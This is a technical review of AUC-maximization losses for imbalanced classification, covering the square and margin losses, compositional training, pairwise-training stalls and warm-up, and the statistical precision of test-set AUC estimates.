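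### Two faults of the square loss

The targets in the regression view explain both faults that Yuan and colleagues found in the square loss. They illustrate the faults with a one-parameter model, f(x) = θx, at θ = 1.

Suppose a model with score θx and θ = 1 scores a positive at x = 1 and a negative at x = −1, and the class means are a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The pair is in the right order with a margin of 2. But the target for positives is 1 + b = 0.5, and this positive scores 1, so the update lowers θ, to 0.9 with the step size in this example. Because the loss penalises both examples for being too easy, the positive's score falls to 0.9 and the negative's rises to −0.9.

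In this example the AUC does not change, because every positive value of θ gives the same ranking. The AUC can fall only in a model with more parameters, where a step that pulls back the easy examples also moves the hard ones. Yuan and colleagues show this with a two-layer network on toy data, where adding easy examples to the training set distorted the boundary between the classes.

The other fault concerns outliers, particularly mislabelled examples. Now let a = 0.25 and b = −0.5, and take a positive example at x = 0.25 that is mislabelled as negative. It scores 0.25, as a typical positive should. The target for negatives is a − 1 = −0.75, so the example's score is 1 unit too high, while a typical negative's score of −0.5 is only 0.25 too high. The loss therefore pushes the mislabelled example four times as hard as a typical negative, and in the wrong direction.

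### The AUC margin loss

Yuan and colleagues kept the two variances and changed the third term. In place of (1 − a + b)² they put the square of the positive part of g − a + b, where g is an adjustable target gap:

$$\mathrm{Var}_+ + \mathrm{Var}_- + \max(0,\; g - a + b)^2.$$

This term is zero once the class means are at least g apart. The same identity as before turns it into a maximum over α, but now α must not be negative. The training loop therefore needs one extra operation, which sets α to zero after any step that makes it negative.

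When the force on the positives' scores is averaged, the deviations f(x) − a cancel, leaving a net upward push proportional to α. The negatives get an equal net push down, so α measures how strongly the loss separates the two classes. Under the square loss, α turns negative when the gap exceeds the target, and the loss then pulls the classes back together. The margin loss prevents this by stopping α at zero.

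The margin loss reduces the penalty on easy examples but does not remove it. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, the gap between the class means is 1.5, above the target of 1. The square loss then pushes a positive that scores 0.75 down towards a target of 0.5, while the margin loss pushes it up towards the class mean of 1. Both losses push down a positive that scores 1.25, but the margin loss pushes a third as hard. In the example of the easy pair at 1 and −1, the gap between the class means is exactly 1, so α is zero under both losses and they make the same update.

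It helps even less with outliers. Yuan and colleagues calculate that the wrong-way push on the mislabelled example at x = 0.25 equals the target gap g, so a smaller g gives a smaller push. Their formula holds only while g is larger than the actual gap, which is 0.75. When g is below 0.75, α is zero and the push stays at f(x) − b = 0.75. Lowering g can therefore remove at most a quarter of the push.

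The remaining sensitivity to label noise comes from the variance terms, which the margin loss does not change. Suppose ten examples are labelled positive. Nine are labelled correctly and score 0.9, while the tenth is really a negative and scores 0.1. The mean is 0.82, and the mislabelled example contributes 90% of the variance. Even with α at zero, the loss pushes its score up in proportion to 0.72 and each of the other nine down in proportion to 0.08, so the total downward push equals the upward push.

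The constraint on α also does not change the minimum if the model is free to rescale its scores. If the class means were further apart than the target, shrinking all the scores by a common factor until the gap equals the target would lower both variances and leave the third term at zero, so the original scores could not have been the minimum. The gap at the minimum is therefore never larger than the target, and in that range the margin loss equals a square loss with the same target. Any benefit of the margin loss must come from the path that training takes or from something that fixes the scale of the scores. Yuan and colleagues fix the scale by normalising the scores within each batch before computing either loss, which they found improved the results.

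Their experiments support a modest advantage for the margin loss. They trained two network designs on imbalanced versions of four standard image datasets, at 1% and 10% prevalence. The margin loss had a higher average test AUC than the square loss in 15 of the 16 comparisons. At 1% prevalence the gains ran from 0.006 to 0.034, often less than the standard deviation over five runs. They tuned the target gap for the margin loss, with best values averaging between 0.5 and 0.8, but kept it at 1 for the square loss. Some of the gain may therefore be due to tuning.

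One experiment does isolate the constraint that α must not be negative. It used cat and dog images with 40% extra easy positives and 1% wrong labels, fixed the target gap at 0.1, and compared training with and without the constraint. Training with the constraint converged faster and reached a higher test AUC. The constraint should matter most at a target this low, so the result shows that the mechanism works but gives little indication of how large the effect is at ordinary settings.

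Zhu and others generalised the three-term structure in 2022 by allowing other functions in the last term, with the square loss and the margin loss as special cases. *Solving Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization via Multi-block-Single-probe Estimator* (2026) uses the same objective to train one network on several tasks at once, maximising the average AUC.

### Combining cross-entropy and AUC steps

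On simple image datasets, Yuan and colleagues could train with the margin loss from the start. On harder medical images this gave poor results, and they conjectured that the early layers learn worse features from the AUC loss alone. They instead trained first with cross-entropy, reset the last layer to random values, and then trained all layers with the AUC loss. An ensemble of networks trained this way took first place in the CheXpert competition in August 2020.

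Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Training for End-to-End Deep AUC Maximization*, looked for a way to avoid separate phases. They attribute the poor features to class weighting. At 1% prevalence, half of the total weight in an AUC loss falls on 1% of the examples, whereas cross-entropy weights all examples equally and so learns from the full variety of images. Their objective evaluates the AUC loss after a step of cross-entropy training:

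$$\min_\theta\; L_{\mathrm{AUC}}\big(\theta - \tau\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta)\big),$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and τ for the size of the inner step. Each update first takes a trial step down the cross-entropy gradient, then computes the AUC gradient at the trial point and applies it to the original parameters. The exact gradient also contains second derivatives of the cross-entropy, which they leave out in practice. The method uses separate batches for the two gradients, keeps a running average of the trial points to reduce noise, and can take up to three inner steps.

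For small τ, the compositional objective is approximately the AUC loss minus τ times the dot product of the two gradients, plus a penalty on the size of the cross-entropy gradient. It therefore favours parameters at which a small gradient step on either loss also reduces the other. At the minimum of a weighted sum of the two losses, by contrast, the gradients point in opposite directions, so a small step that reduces one loss increases the other.

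The table gives test AUCs for cross-entropy, the margin loss from scratch, the weighted sum, the better of two two-stage methods, and compositional training. All the AUC losses have a target gap of 1.

| Dataset | CE | AUC from scratch | Weighted sum | Two-stage | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, 1% positive | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.770 | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 1% positive | 0.689 | 0.728 | 0.735 | 0.708 | 0.739 |
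| Melanoma | 0.879 | 0.868 | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.900 |
| CheXpert | 0.892 | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| Mammograms | 0.949 | 0.929 | 0.957 | 0.942 | 0.981 |

Compositional training performed best on every dataset, and its lead was largest on melanoma and mammograms, where the AUC loss from scratch did worse than plain cross-entropy. However, each of its updates takes several backward passes, and the table compares methods at equal numbers of passes through the data. When Yuan and colleagues gave all methods the same running time on CIFAR-10 at 10% prevalence, compositional training reached 0.944, the weighted sum 0.943, cross-entropy 0.925 and both two-stage methods 0.917. On that dataset, most of the gain came from using both losses throughout training, which the weighted sum also does.

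### A hinge-type loss from summary statistics

The min-max form depends on the square loss, which causes both faults. The hinge loss has neither, but its corner prevents it from being computed exactly from means and variances. *Online AUC Optimization Based on Second-order Surrogate Loss* (Luo, Cheng and Zhang, 2025) replaces the hinge loss with an upper bound that can be computed this way.

Their method is for online learning with a linear model. When an example arrives, let μ be its average pair margin against all earlier examples of the other class, and σ² the variance of those margins. As in the 2013 method, both follow from the stored mean and covariance matrix of the inputs. Many different sets of past examples share the same μ and σ², and each gives its own average hinge loss. The largest value any of them can give is at most

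$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(1-\mu) + \sqrt{(1-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2}\Big],$$

and the method minimises this bound. It exceeds the hinge loss at the average margin, max(0, 1 − μ), by no more than σ/2. For the misranked positive at 0.4 in the seven-example dataset, μ is 0.1 and σ² is 0.035. The bound is 0.910, and the true average hinge loss is 0.900.

The bound grows linearly with the error, not quadratically, when an example has a very large negative μ, and it falls towards zero for easy examples. It therefore avoids most of the problems that Yuan and colleagues identified in the square loss, including the sensitivity to outliers that the margin loss retains.

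Luo and colleagues also prove a guarantee in terms of regret, the total loss of the online learner minus the total loss of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. If inputs have length at most 1 and the loss includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the parameter vector, then after T examples

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{18\,(1 + \ln T)}{\lambda}.$$

The bound they quote for the 2013 square-loss method grows with the square root of T. They credit the improvement to the new loss, whose gradient has length at most 3. The penalty matters as much because it makes the objective strongly convex. Logarithmic regret is the standard result for strongly convex losses with bounded gradients.

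The usefulness of the guarantee depends on λ. With λ = 0.01, the regret bound is about 18,400 after 10,000 examples, although a model that scores everything zero has a loss of only 1 per example, or 10,000 in total. The bound becomes informative after about 20,000 examples, and after a million it allows an average excess loss of 0.027 per example. The regret is measured in the surrogate loss, not in AUC. Memory use again grows with the square of the number of features, which rules out raw images. Luo and colleagues extend the method to nonlinear models through kernels, functions that measure the similarity between two examples, but that version again needs buffers of past examples.

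## Why pairwise training can stall

Yuan and colleagues had to train with cross-entropy on medical images before switching to an AUC loss, and they blamed the features a network learns from the AUC loss alone. Chen and colleagues instead point to the updates. In their experiments, models trained with a pairwise loss sometimes ranked barely better than chance on a task where cross-entropy worked well. They argue that training can reach a state in which many pairs are badly out of order, but neither the average update nor the random variation between batches does much to correct them.

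### Severe errors and bad regions

A severe ranking error is a pair whose margin is −M or lower, for some chosen M above zero. Let R be the average loss over all pairs and Φ the part of it that comes from severe errors. Among all directions in which the model's parameters can move, the one opposite to the gradient of Φ reduces Φ fastest. Call this direction v and give it length 1. The drift along v is the distance the average update moves in that direction, before multiplying by the step size:

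$$d = -\nabla R\cdot v = \lVert\nabla\Phi\rVert - \nabla(R-\Phi)\cdot v.$$

The right-hand side separates the severe pairs from all the others. Drift is weak if the pushes from the severe pairs nearly cancel, for example because raising the score of one misranked positive lowers the score of another. It is also weak if the other pairs push almost as hard in the opposite direction.

A bad region is a set of parameter values where severe errors are common and both the drift and the variation between batches along v are weak. It need not be a minimum of the loss, because the parameters may still be free to move in other directions. Many errors alone do not make a region bad. An untrained model puts about half of all pairs in the wrong order, but training usually fixes this quickly.

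### Where the noise in a batch of pairs comes from

When drift is weak, movement along v depends on noise, the difference between a random batch's gradient and the average gradient. Let $\psi_{ij}$ be the contribution of the pair made of positive i and negative j to the gradient along v. It splits into four parts:

$$\psi_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}.$$

Here μ is the average over all pairs, $a_i$ is the amount by which positive i's average over all negatives differs from μ, $b_j$ is the same for negative j, and $c_{ij}$ is whatever is left over for that particular pair. Statisticians call this the Hoeffding decomposition. For a batch of B positives and B negatives, the variance of the gradient along v is

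$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)}{B} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{B^2}.$$

The batch contains B² pairs but only B different values of $a_i$, each shared by B pairs, so averaging reduces their variance only by a factor of B. The pair-interaction terms $c_{ij}$ are uncorrelated from pair to pair, even when two pairs share an example, so averaging reduces their variance by a factor of B². If all three variances are 1 and B is 32, the per-example terms contribute 0.0625 to the noise variance and the pair-interaction term contributes 0.001. Without the per-example terms, the noise variance would be 65 times smaller.

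The per-example terms vanish when the average pair gradient along v is the same for all positives and the same for all negatives. In an exact example from Chen and colleagues, each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the score is θ times the input, and the loss is m². A pair's gradient is 0 if its two inputs are equal and 8θ if they differ, so every example averages 4θ and only the interaction term remains. They also build this example into Transformers of any depth.

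The construction has limited implications because its positives and negatives have the same distribution, so no scorer could rank them better than chance. Its loss, m², is also smallest when all pairs are tied. With the usual target margin of 1, the loss is (1 − m)², the per-example terms contribute 8/B to the variance, and the collapse disappears.

### How long an escape takes

A random walk whose steps have standard deviation ν spreads about ν√T in T steps, so it needs about r²/ν² steps to cover a distance r. Chen and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on the expected time to move a distance r along v. With a fixed step size, ν² is proportional to the variance of the batch gradient. The lower bound therefore grows in proportion to the batch size B when the per-example terms are present, and to B² in a fully collapsed bad region, where they vanish. Growth in proportion to B also occurs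 with cross-entropy, whose gradient noise has a variance of order 1/B.

A simulation illustrates the difference with a point moving in a one-dimensional landscape that has two valleys separated by a ridge. At each step, the point slides downhill and receives a random kick. With B = 8, the kicks have a standard deviation of 0.25 under 1/B noise and 0.09 under 1/B² noise. In 12,000 runs with each kind of noise, the point crossed the ridge within 180 steps in 76% of runs under 1/B noise and 3% under 1/B² noise.

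The simulation assumes the two noise levels, so it is not evidence that real networks have them. The size of the contrast also depends on the time limit. For this distance, r²/ν² is about 60 steps with the larger kicks and 480 with the smaller ones, and the limit of 180 lies between them.

The theory assumes plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size, a fresh random batch at every step, a fixed direction v and very weak drift. The version of the bound that allows drift limits the average movement per step to 8ν²/r, so in a collapsed region this movement must shrink like 1/B² as batches grow. A constant drift d, however small, covers the distance r in r/(ηd) steps regardless of batch size, where η is the step size. The B² law can therefore hold only while drift is negligible compared with the noise.

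There are two further gaps between the theorem and practice. For 15 of their 16 tasks, Chen and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and so may partly undo a reduction in noise. Also, v is the steepest direction for the loss but not necessarily the noisiest, and a slightly less steep direction could have much more noise. This weakens their argument that v is an optimistic choice because it reduces severe errors fastest, and that escape in other directions may be even harder.

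### Batches with few positives

With $B_+$ positives and $B_-$ negatives, the variance becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{B_+} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(b)}{B_-} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{B_+B_-}.$$

At 1% prevalence, a random batch of 128 examples has about one positive on average. If the three variances are 1, a batch with one positive and 127 negatives has a gradient variance of 1.016, against 0.031 for a batch with 64 of each. Increasing the negatives to 1,023 only reduces the variance to 1.002, because the single positive appears in every pair and its noise doesn't average out.

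The same formula also changes the escape time inside a bad region. If the number of positives stays fixed while the batch grows, the interaction term falls only like 1/$B_-$, so the bound grows in proportion to the batch size. It grows as B² only if both classes grow together. Having few positives therefore leaves more noise to help training escape a bad region, but everywhere else that noise makes the useful part of the update harder to follow.

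*Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025), a paper on predicting rare values, uses stratified sampling to give every batch roughly the same make-up as the training set. This prevents batches with no rare examples, but at 1% prevalence a batch of 128 would still have only one or two positives. *Benchmarking Deep AUROC Optimization* (2022) instead tunes the share of positives in each batch. Chen and colleagues fix the share at a quarter, so each of their batches for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight language model, has 6 positives and 18 negatives.

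### Hinge and squared-hinge when every pair violates the margin

Early in training, most pairs have margins below the target. When all the pairs in a batch do, the hinge update reduces to the difference between the two classes' average responses. If those averages are equal along v, the update has no component in that direction, however badly ordered the pairs are.

Suppose two positives score −0.5 and 0.9, a negative scores 0, and the target margin is 1, so both pairs violate the margin. Suppose also that moving the model's parameters a distance t along some direction raises the lower positive's score by t, lowers the higher one's by t, and leaves the negative's unchanged. The total hinge loss is (1.5 − t) + (0.1 + t) = 1.6 for every small t, so its gradient along that direction is zero. The total squared-hinge loss is (1.5 − t)² + (0.1 + t)², which at t = 0 pushes the lower positive up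 15 times as hard as the higher one. This loss is smallest at t = 0.7, where both positives score 0.2 and the AUC has risen from 0.5 to 1.

When every pair violates the margin, the squared hinge loss equals the square loss, so minimising it also reduces the variance of scores within each class. This pulls low-scoring positives up and high-scoring negatives down towards their class means, an effect Chen and colleagues call the within-class correction.

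The correction can also lower AUC. If the lower positive starts at −2 instead of −0.5, the squared-hinge loss is smallest when both positives score −0.55, and the AUC falls from 0.5 to 0. Extra weight on severe errors helps when the model can fix them without misordering pairs that are already correct. But a severe error may come from a wrong label, in which case the model should not fix it.

Chen and colleagues also compare the noise of the two losses, assuming that all positives respond equally to a move along v and that all negatives respond equally to each other. The hinge gradient along v then has no variance, while the squared-hinge gradient has variance of order 1/B. However, that variance is proportional to the squared difference between the two classes' responses, and the same difference is the hinge loss's drift. Hinge therefore has nonzero drift whenever squared-hinge has noise,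 so the example does not show squared-hinge escaping where hinge is stuck.

The B² law also cannot explain a stall under hinge loss in such a batch. Each pair's contribution is one example's response minus another's, so the interaction term is zero. A hinge loss that stalls this way has no drift left, and its noise is either of order 1/B or zero.

### Results on sixteen tasks

Chen and colleagues compared cross-entropy with five pairwise losses on eight vision tasks and eight language tasks. They trained with each pairwise loss both with and without a cross-entropy warm-up. They chose the target margin and warm-up length on validation data and averaged results over five random seeds. The vision models were ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and the language models were Qwen2.5-1.5B and the smaller DistilBERT.

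The table gives test AUC in percent, with standard deviations, for seven combinations. ANLI and SNLI contain sentence pairs, and the model has to distinguish neutral pairs (N) from pairs in which one sentence contradicts the other (C) or follows from it (E). HAM10000 contains images of skin lesions, with melanomas as the positives.

| Task and model | Positives in training | CE | Hinge | Warm-up, then hinge | Squared-hinge | Warm-up, then squared-hinge |
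|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R3 C/N, Qwen | 50% | 72.4 ± 1.5 | 52.0 ± 2.1 | 70.4 ± 1.7 | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 72.2 ± 0.6 |
| SNLI E/N, Qwen | 50% | 96.7 ± 0.3 | 80.6 ± 14.4 | 94.7 ± 2.3 | 96.6 ± 0.3 | 96.7 ± 0.4 |
| Rice leaf disease, DenseNet121 | 50% | 72.5 ± 6.6 | 70.9 ± 7.7 | 74.0 ± 6.3 | 71.5 ± 7.3 | 75.7 ± 8.6 |
| HAM10000, DenseNet121 | 14% | 96.5 ± 0.6 | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 96.1 ± 0.6 | 97.3 ± 0.4 | 97.7 ± 0.2 |
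| Rare dog breeds, ResNet50 | 3% | 91.3 ± 1.0 | 79.5 ± 3.8 | 82.3 ± 2.8 | 95.8 ± 0.1 | 94.4 ± 0.4 |
| Fear in online comments, Qwen | 1.4% | 95.2 ± 1.2 | 93.4 ± 0.8 | 94.9 ± 1.0 | 96.3 ± 0.9 | 97.0 ± 0.6 |
| Fear in online comments, DistilBERT | 1.4% | 94.7 ± 0.6 | 93.5 ± 0.7 | 93.8 ± 1.7 | 95.6 ± 0.8 | 96.5 ± 0.3 |

Direct hinge training on ANLI R3 C/N ended 20 points below cross-entropy, a gap about ten times the standard deviation. Warm-up recovered 18 of those points. On SNLI the gap was 16 points and the standard deviation was 14, probably because some of the five runs trained normally and others stalled.

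Squared-hinge is much safer, but on these two tasks it only ties with cross-entropy. On HAM10000 its advantage after warm-up is 1.2 points, twice the standard deviation of cross-entropy. On rice leaves, which has 36 training images and 28 test images, the advantage is 3.3 points, but the standard deviations are 6.6 and 8.6.

In 9 of the 25 combinations of model and task, the better of the two squared-hinge versions beats cross-entropy by more than the larger of the two standard deviations. Seven of those 9 are among the 8 combinations where positives make up a third or less of the training data. The other 2 are among the 17 where the classes are equal or nearly so.

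This is decent evidence that a good pairwise loss helps when positives are scarce and does little otherwise. The comparison slightly favours squared-hinge, because the better version was chosen by its test score and because tuning on the vision tasks could try up to 90 combinations of target margin and warm-up length, two settings that cross-entropy doesn't have.

Chen and colleagues also ran the AUC margin loss from a software library on 17 combinations and report that their own results are better in 13. The comparison is uneven because they kept the library's target margin at 1 but used the best validated setting for their own results. Two of their own figures are cross-entropy results.

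Larger experiments on many classes complicate the case for squared-hinge. On iNaturalist, with 437,513 photographs of 8,142 species, the mean AUC over all pairs of species was 96.6 for cross-entropy, 92.5 for direct hinge and 89.2 for direct squared-hinge. After warm-up, hinge and squared-hinge both reached 99.7. Training did not resample the classes, so in a batch of 128 most species had no positive example and the rest usually had one. The variance formula suggests that such updates are extremely noisy, which may be why severity weighting did not help. On CheXpert, the chest X-ray dataset, warmed-up hinge beat warmed-up squared-hinge on two of three sets of diseases.

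### Evidence that bad regions occur in real training

The AUC results fit the theory, but many of them could also be explained by hinge simply being a poor loss. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the noise directly at training checkpoints, on one vision task and two language tasks. They fixed the direction v at each checkpoint, drew thousands of batches with 4 to 64 examples per class, and measured how the variance of the severe pairs' gradient along v fell as batches grew.

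On a logarithmic plot, variance that falls as 1/B has a slope of −1, and variance that falls as 1/B² has a slope of −2. A mixture has a slope of −(1 + s), where s is the interaction term's share of the variance. The slopes were between −1.03 and −1.10 at points with strong drift, and between −1.14 and −1.60 at points with weak drift. The interaction term therefore supplied roughly 3% to 10% of the variance at the strong-drift points and 14% to 60% at the weak-drift points.

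This supports the direction of the prediction but not the B² law, since the per-example terms never vanished. They shrink more slowly, so they dominate again in larger batches, where the slope returns to −1. Chen and colleagues also sorted the points by drift alone, but a well-trained model with few severe errors left would have weak drift on those errors too, without being in a bad region. The steepest slopes came from squared-hinge runs on SNLI, which ended level with cross-entropy.

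In another test, they took models partway through direct hinge training and added random noise along v at every update, forwards or backwards with equal probability. For comparison, they added noise of the same size in random directions. A run counted as a rescue if its AUC rose by at least half a point and its share of misranked pairs fell by at least as much, and as a harm if both moved that far the other way. Across 40 runs, noise along v produced 8 rescues and 19 harms, while noise in random directions produced one rescue and one harm.

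The result confirms that v matters, but it fits poorly with the idea that a lack of noise along v holds training back, because adding that noise lowered the average AUC by 2.5 points on the dog breeds and 1.3 points on eye scans. Random directions are also a weak control. In a network with millions of parameters, nearly all random noise falls in directions that barely affect the loss, so noise along any sensitive direction might have had a similar effect.

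### What warm-up does

Warm-up was common practice before anyone explained it in these terms. Liu and colleagues trained with ordinary gradient descent for up to 2,000 steps before starting their AUC algorithm, and reported faster convergence and usually a higher AUC. *LibAUC* (2023), which describes a software library for such losses, reports gains on CheXpert from training for one pass with cross-entropy, reinitialising the last layer, and then training for two passes with the AUC loss.

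Chen and colleagues explain the benefit through a bound. Let $R_{\mathrm{CE}}$ be the average cross-entropy loss on positives plus the average on negatives. The share of pairs with a margin of −M or lower is then at most

$$\frac{R_{\mathrm{CE}}}{\ln(1+e^{M/2})}.$$

If a positive scores at least M below a negative, either the positive scores −M/2 or lower or the negative scores M/2 or higher. The cross-entropy loss on that example is then at least ln(1 + e^(M/2)), so few examples can be scored this badly when the total loss is small. With $R_{\mathrm{CE}}$ = 0.2, the positive can score 2 or more below the negative in at most 15% of pairs. A model that scores everything 0 has $R_{\mathrm{CE}}$ = 1.39, which puts the bound for M = 2 above 100%, so the bound becomes informative only after some training.

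The two classes count equally in $R_{\mathrm{CE}}$, which matters when positives are rare. At 1% prevalence, a model that gives every input a probability of 0.01 has an ordinary cross-entropy of 0.056, but its $R_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is 4.6. A low ordinary loss during warm-up therefore does not guarantee few severe errors unless the classes are reweighted or resampled. Having few severe errors does not guarantee a good ranking either, since this model has none but its AUC is 0.5.

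A second simulation shows how much the starting point can matter. Chen and colleagues trained a two-parameter model on 88 artificial examples from three starting points. From the worst one, training directly with the hinge loss ended with an AUC of 0.60, and with the squared-hinge loss 0.62. With a warm-up of 26 cross-entropy steps, hinge reached 0.90 and squared-hinge 0.98. From the best starting point, both losses reached 0.98 without warm-up. These runs used the gradient over all the data, so the stall came from weak drift alone, without batch noise.

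*Optimizing Two-way Partial AUC with an End-to-end Framework* (2022) reports that performance drops sharply without warm-up when the loss uses only the lowest-scoring positives and the highest-scoring negatives. It suggests a different explanation, that a large network overfits these hard examples if it sees only them from the start. Overfitting should leave few errors on the training data, but Chen and colleagues found that the share of misranked pairs in training batches stayed high for many updates in direct hinge training for full AUC. Both explanations could be right, each for its own objective.

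Warm-up does not always help. With squared-hinge, it lowered AUC from 95.8 to 94.4 on the dog breeds and from 83.9 to 81.3 on eye scans with ResNet50. For detecting annoyance in online comments with DistilBERT, the warmed-up square and logistic losses had exactly the same mean and standard deviation as cross-entropy, 83.97 ± 0.35. The most likely reason is that the pairwise phase never improved on the warm-up model, so validation selected a model saved before the switch.

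### Why pretrained models need it less

A pretrained model may already separate the classes well enough that few pairs are severely misranked. Fine-tuning often changes only a small set of added parameters, as in LoRA, which Chen and colleagues used for both language models. They prove that if severe errors are rare and per-example noise is present throughout a neighbourhood of the starting point, both remain true while training stays in that neighbourhood. This result nearly restates its assumptions, so the support has to come from experiments.

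In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues compared random starting weights with weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, in 45 matched settings. The average gain from warm-up was smaller and varied less with pretrained weights, though they ran no significance test. With the squared-hinge loss, warm-up added an average of 0.2 points for the language model Qwen and 0.9 points for DistilBERT, which fits their view that a stronger pretrained model gives training a better starting point.

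With hinge loss, the pattern reverses. On the six sentence-pair tasks, warm-up added 12 to 20 points with Qwen and 4 to 9 with DistilBERT. Qwen, the stronger pretrained model, stalled more under direct hinge training, so pretraining does not remove the need for warm-up under every loss. The two models also differ in size, learning rate and batch size, any of which could contribute to the gap.

For a run that may have stalled, Chen and colleagues propose checking the training batches in this order:

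1. Track the share of severely misranked pairs, and continue if it is falling.
2. If it stays high, estimate v on one batch, then measure the drift and the per-example noise along v on another. Continue if either is substantial.
3. If both are weak, train with cross-entropy for a while, then repeat the checks before switching back.

They give no numerical thresholds and advise comparing the measurements with earlier ones from the same run.

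## How AUC-trained models perform on held-out data from the same source

The simplest way to test whether a pairwise loss ranks new examples better than cross-entropy is to use held-out data from the same source as the training data. In the sixteen-task comparison by Chen and colleagues, the better squared-hinge version clearly beat cross-entropy mainly where positives were scarce. Other comparisons found similar results, usually with AUC gains of 0.01 to 0.05. Many of these gains are hard to interpret because the test set has few positives or because something besides the loss also changed.

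### How precisely a test set measures AUC

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.90 on a test set with 50 positives and 5,000 negatives. This AUC is an average over 250,000 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each positive appears in 5,000 of them, so if one positive is unusually hard, the model misranks most of its pairs. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured AUC and the true one, is therefore larger than the √(0.09/250,000) = 0.0006 that independent pairs would give.

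Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper gives a standard error that allows for this. Writing A for the AUC,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}.$$

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. If the two comparisons were independent, both probabilities would equal A². The formulas are exact when the scores in each class follow exponential distributions and approximate otherwise.

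In the example, the three terms of the numerator are 0.09, 0.40 and 213.1, so the standard error is 0.029 and a 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.96. The last term, which comes from pairs that share a positive, accounts for more than 99% of the variance. Four times as many positives would therefore halve the standard error, while ten times as many negatives would leave it at 0.029.

If two losses were tested on separate samples of this size, the difference between their AUCs would have a standard error of 0.041. Testing both on the same examples reduces this error, because both models tend to misrank the same cases. But even if the two measured AUCs had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would still be 0.013, so a gap of 0.01 is not enough on its own to show that one loss is better.

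Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2005), in *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, proved a limit that makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. Replacing one positive changes the measured AUC by at most 1/n₊, and replacing one negative changes it by at most 1/n₋. It follows that

$$P\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}} - \mathrm{AUC}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,n_+n_-}{n_++n_-}\,\varepsilon^2\right).$$

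The standard bound for a classifier's error rate has the same form, with the number of test examples in place of the fraction. The fraction in the example is 49.5, so 5,050 test examples bound the AUC about as tightly as 50 would bound an error rate. The resulting 95% interval is ±0.19, wider than the ±0.057 from Hanley and McNeil's formula because the bound must hold in the worst case. The bound also requires a scorer that is fixed before the test set is drawn, so it does not cover the best of several models picked by their test AUC.

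Some published test sets have so few positives that their AUC estimates are imprecise. The melanoma test set in *Benchmarking Deep AUROC Optimization* has 3,312 images, about 50 of them positive. The pairwise hinge, square and squared-hinge losses scored 0.802, 0.810 and 0.821 on it, but these differences are smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.037 at an AUC of 0.82. One of the molecule datasets has 97 test molecules, only one of them positive, so AUC is the share of negatives that score below that molecule. A change to the output layer raised the average AUC on this dataset from 0.721 to 0.985.

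Results tables usually show the standard deviation over several training runs. When all the runs use the same test set, that figure doesn't include the variation due to which positives were sampled for the test set.

### How much a few positives can teach

A model's AUC on its own training data is usually too high, because training has adapted the model to those examples. A generalisation bound limits the excess for every model in a class at once, so it covers whichever one training selects. Sakai, Niu and Sugiyama (2017), in *Semi-Supervised AUC Optimization based on Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, proved a bound for methods that also learn from unlabelled data. Without the unlabelled data, it becomes

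$$1-\mathrm{AUC}(f) \;\le\; \hat R(f) + \frac{h}{\sqrt{\min(n_+,n_-)}}, \qquad h = 2\sqrt{2}\,L\,C_\ell\,C_w\,C_\phi + \tfrac{3}{2}\sqrt{2\ln(6/\delta)},$$

where $\hat R(f)$ is the average surrogate loss over the training pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of misranked pairs exceeds the training loss by no more than a constant divided by the square root of the size of the smaller class.

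The bound assumes that the training positives and negatives are independent draws from the same two distributions as future data. The score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, where the weight vector has norm at most $C_w$ and the feature vector has norm at most $C_\phi$. The surrogate loss must be at least the 0-1 loss and at most $C_\ell$, with a slope of magnitude at most $L$.

With δ = 0.05, the second part of h alone is 4.6. For 50 positives, it adds 0.66 to the bound, which is more than the 0.5 that random scores achieve, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing that addition to 0.05 takes about 8,600 positives. The bound still shows a dependence on the size of the smaller class, so once negatives outnumber positives, collecting more negatives does not improve the bound.

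Deep networks for medical images violate two of the assumptions. They learn their features from the same data, and the images are not all independent because some come from the same patient. CheXpert, for example, averages about 3.4 X-rays for each of its 65,240 patients.

Using all the pairs adds little here too. *Scaling Up ROC-Optimizing Support Vector Machines* (2025) relies on an earlier theorem that a random sample of about as many pairs as there are examples gives the same rate of convergence as all the pairs. For the 2020 melanoma data, that means about 33,000 pairs instead of 19 million, although the constants in the two rates may differ.

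Cross-entropy and AUC training use the same few positives, but an AUC loss gives them half of the total weight, so a large network can reduce its loss more by memorising them. Xv, Li and Yang (2023) warn in *AUC-mixup* that AUC training can overfit severely on small datasets for this reason.

### The medical-image results

The best-known evidence for AUC training comes from Yuan and colleagues, who compared it with cross-entropy and focal loss on four standard image datasets at 1% prevalence. Focal loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model's predicted probability for the correct class rises, so easy examples count less.

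Both AUC losses beat cross-entropy in all eight combinations of dataset and network. The margin loss improved on it by 0.018 to 0.091, averaging 0.043, and the square loss by 0.030 on average. About 70% of the margin loss's average gain therefore did not depend on the margin modification. Focal loss stayed within 0.02 of cross-entropy in every case. Each test set kept all of its thousands of positives, so measurement error is small.

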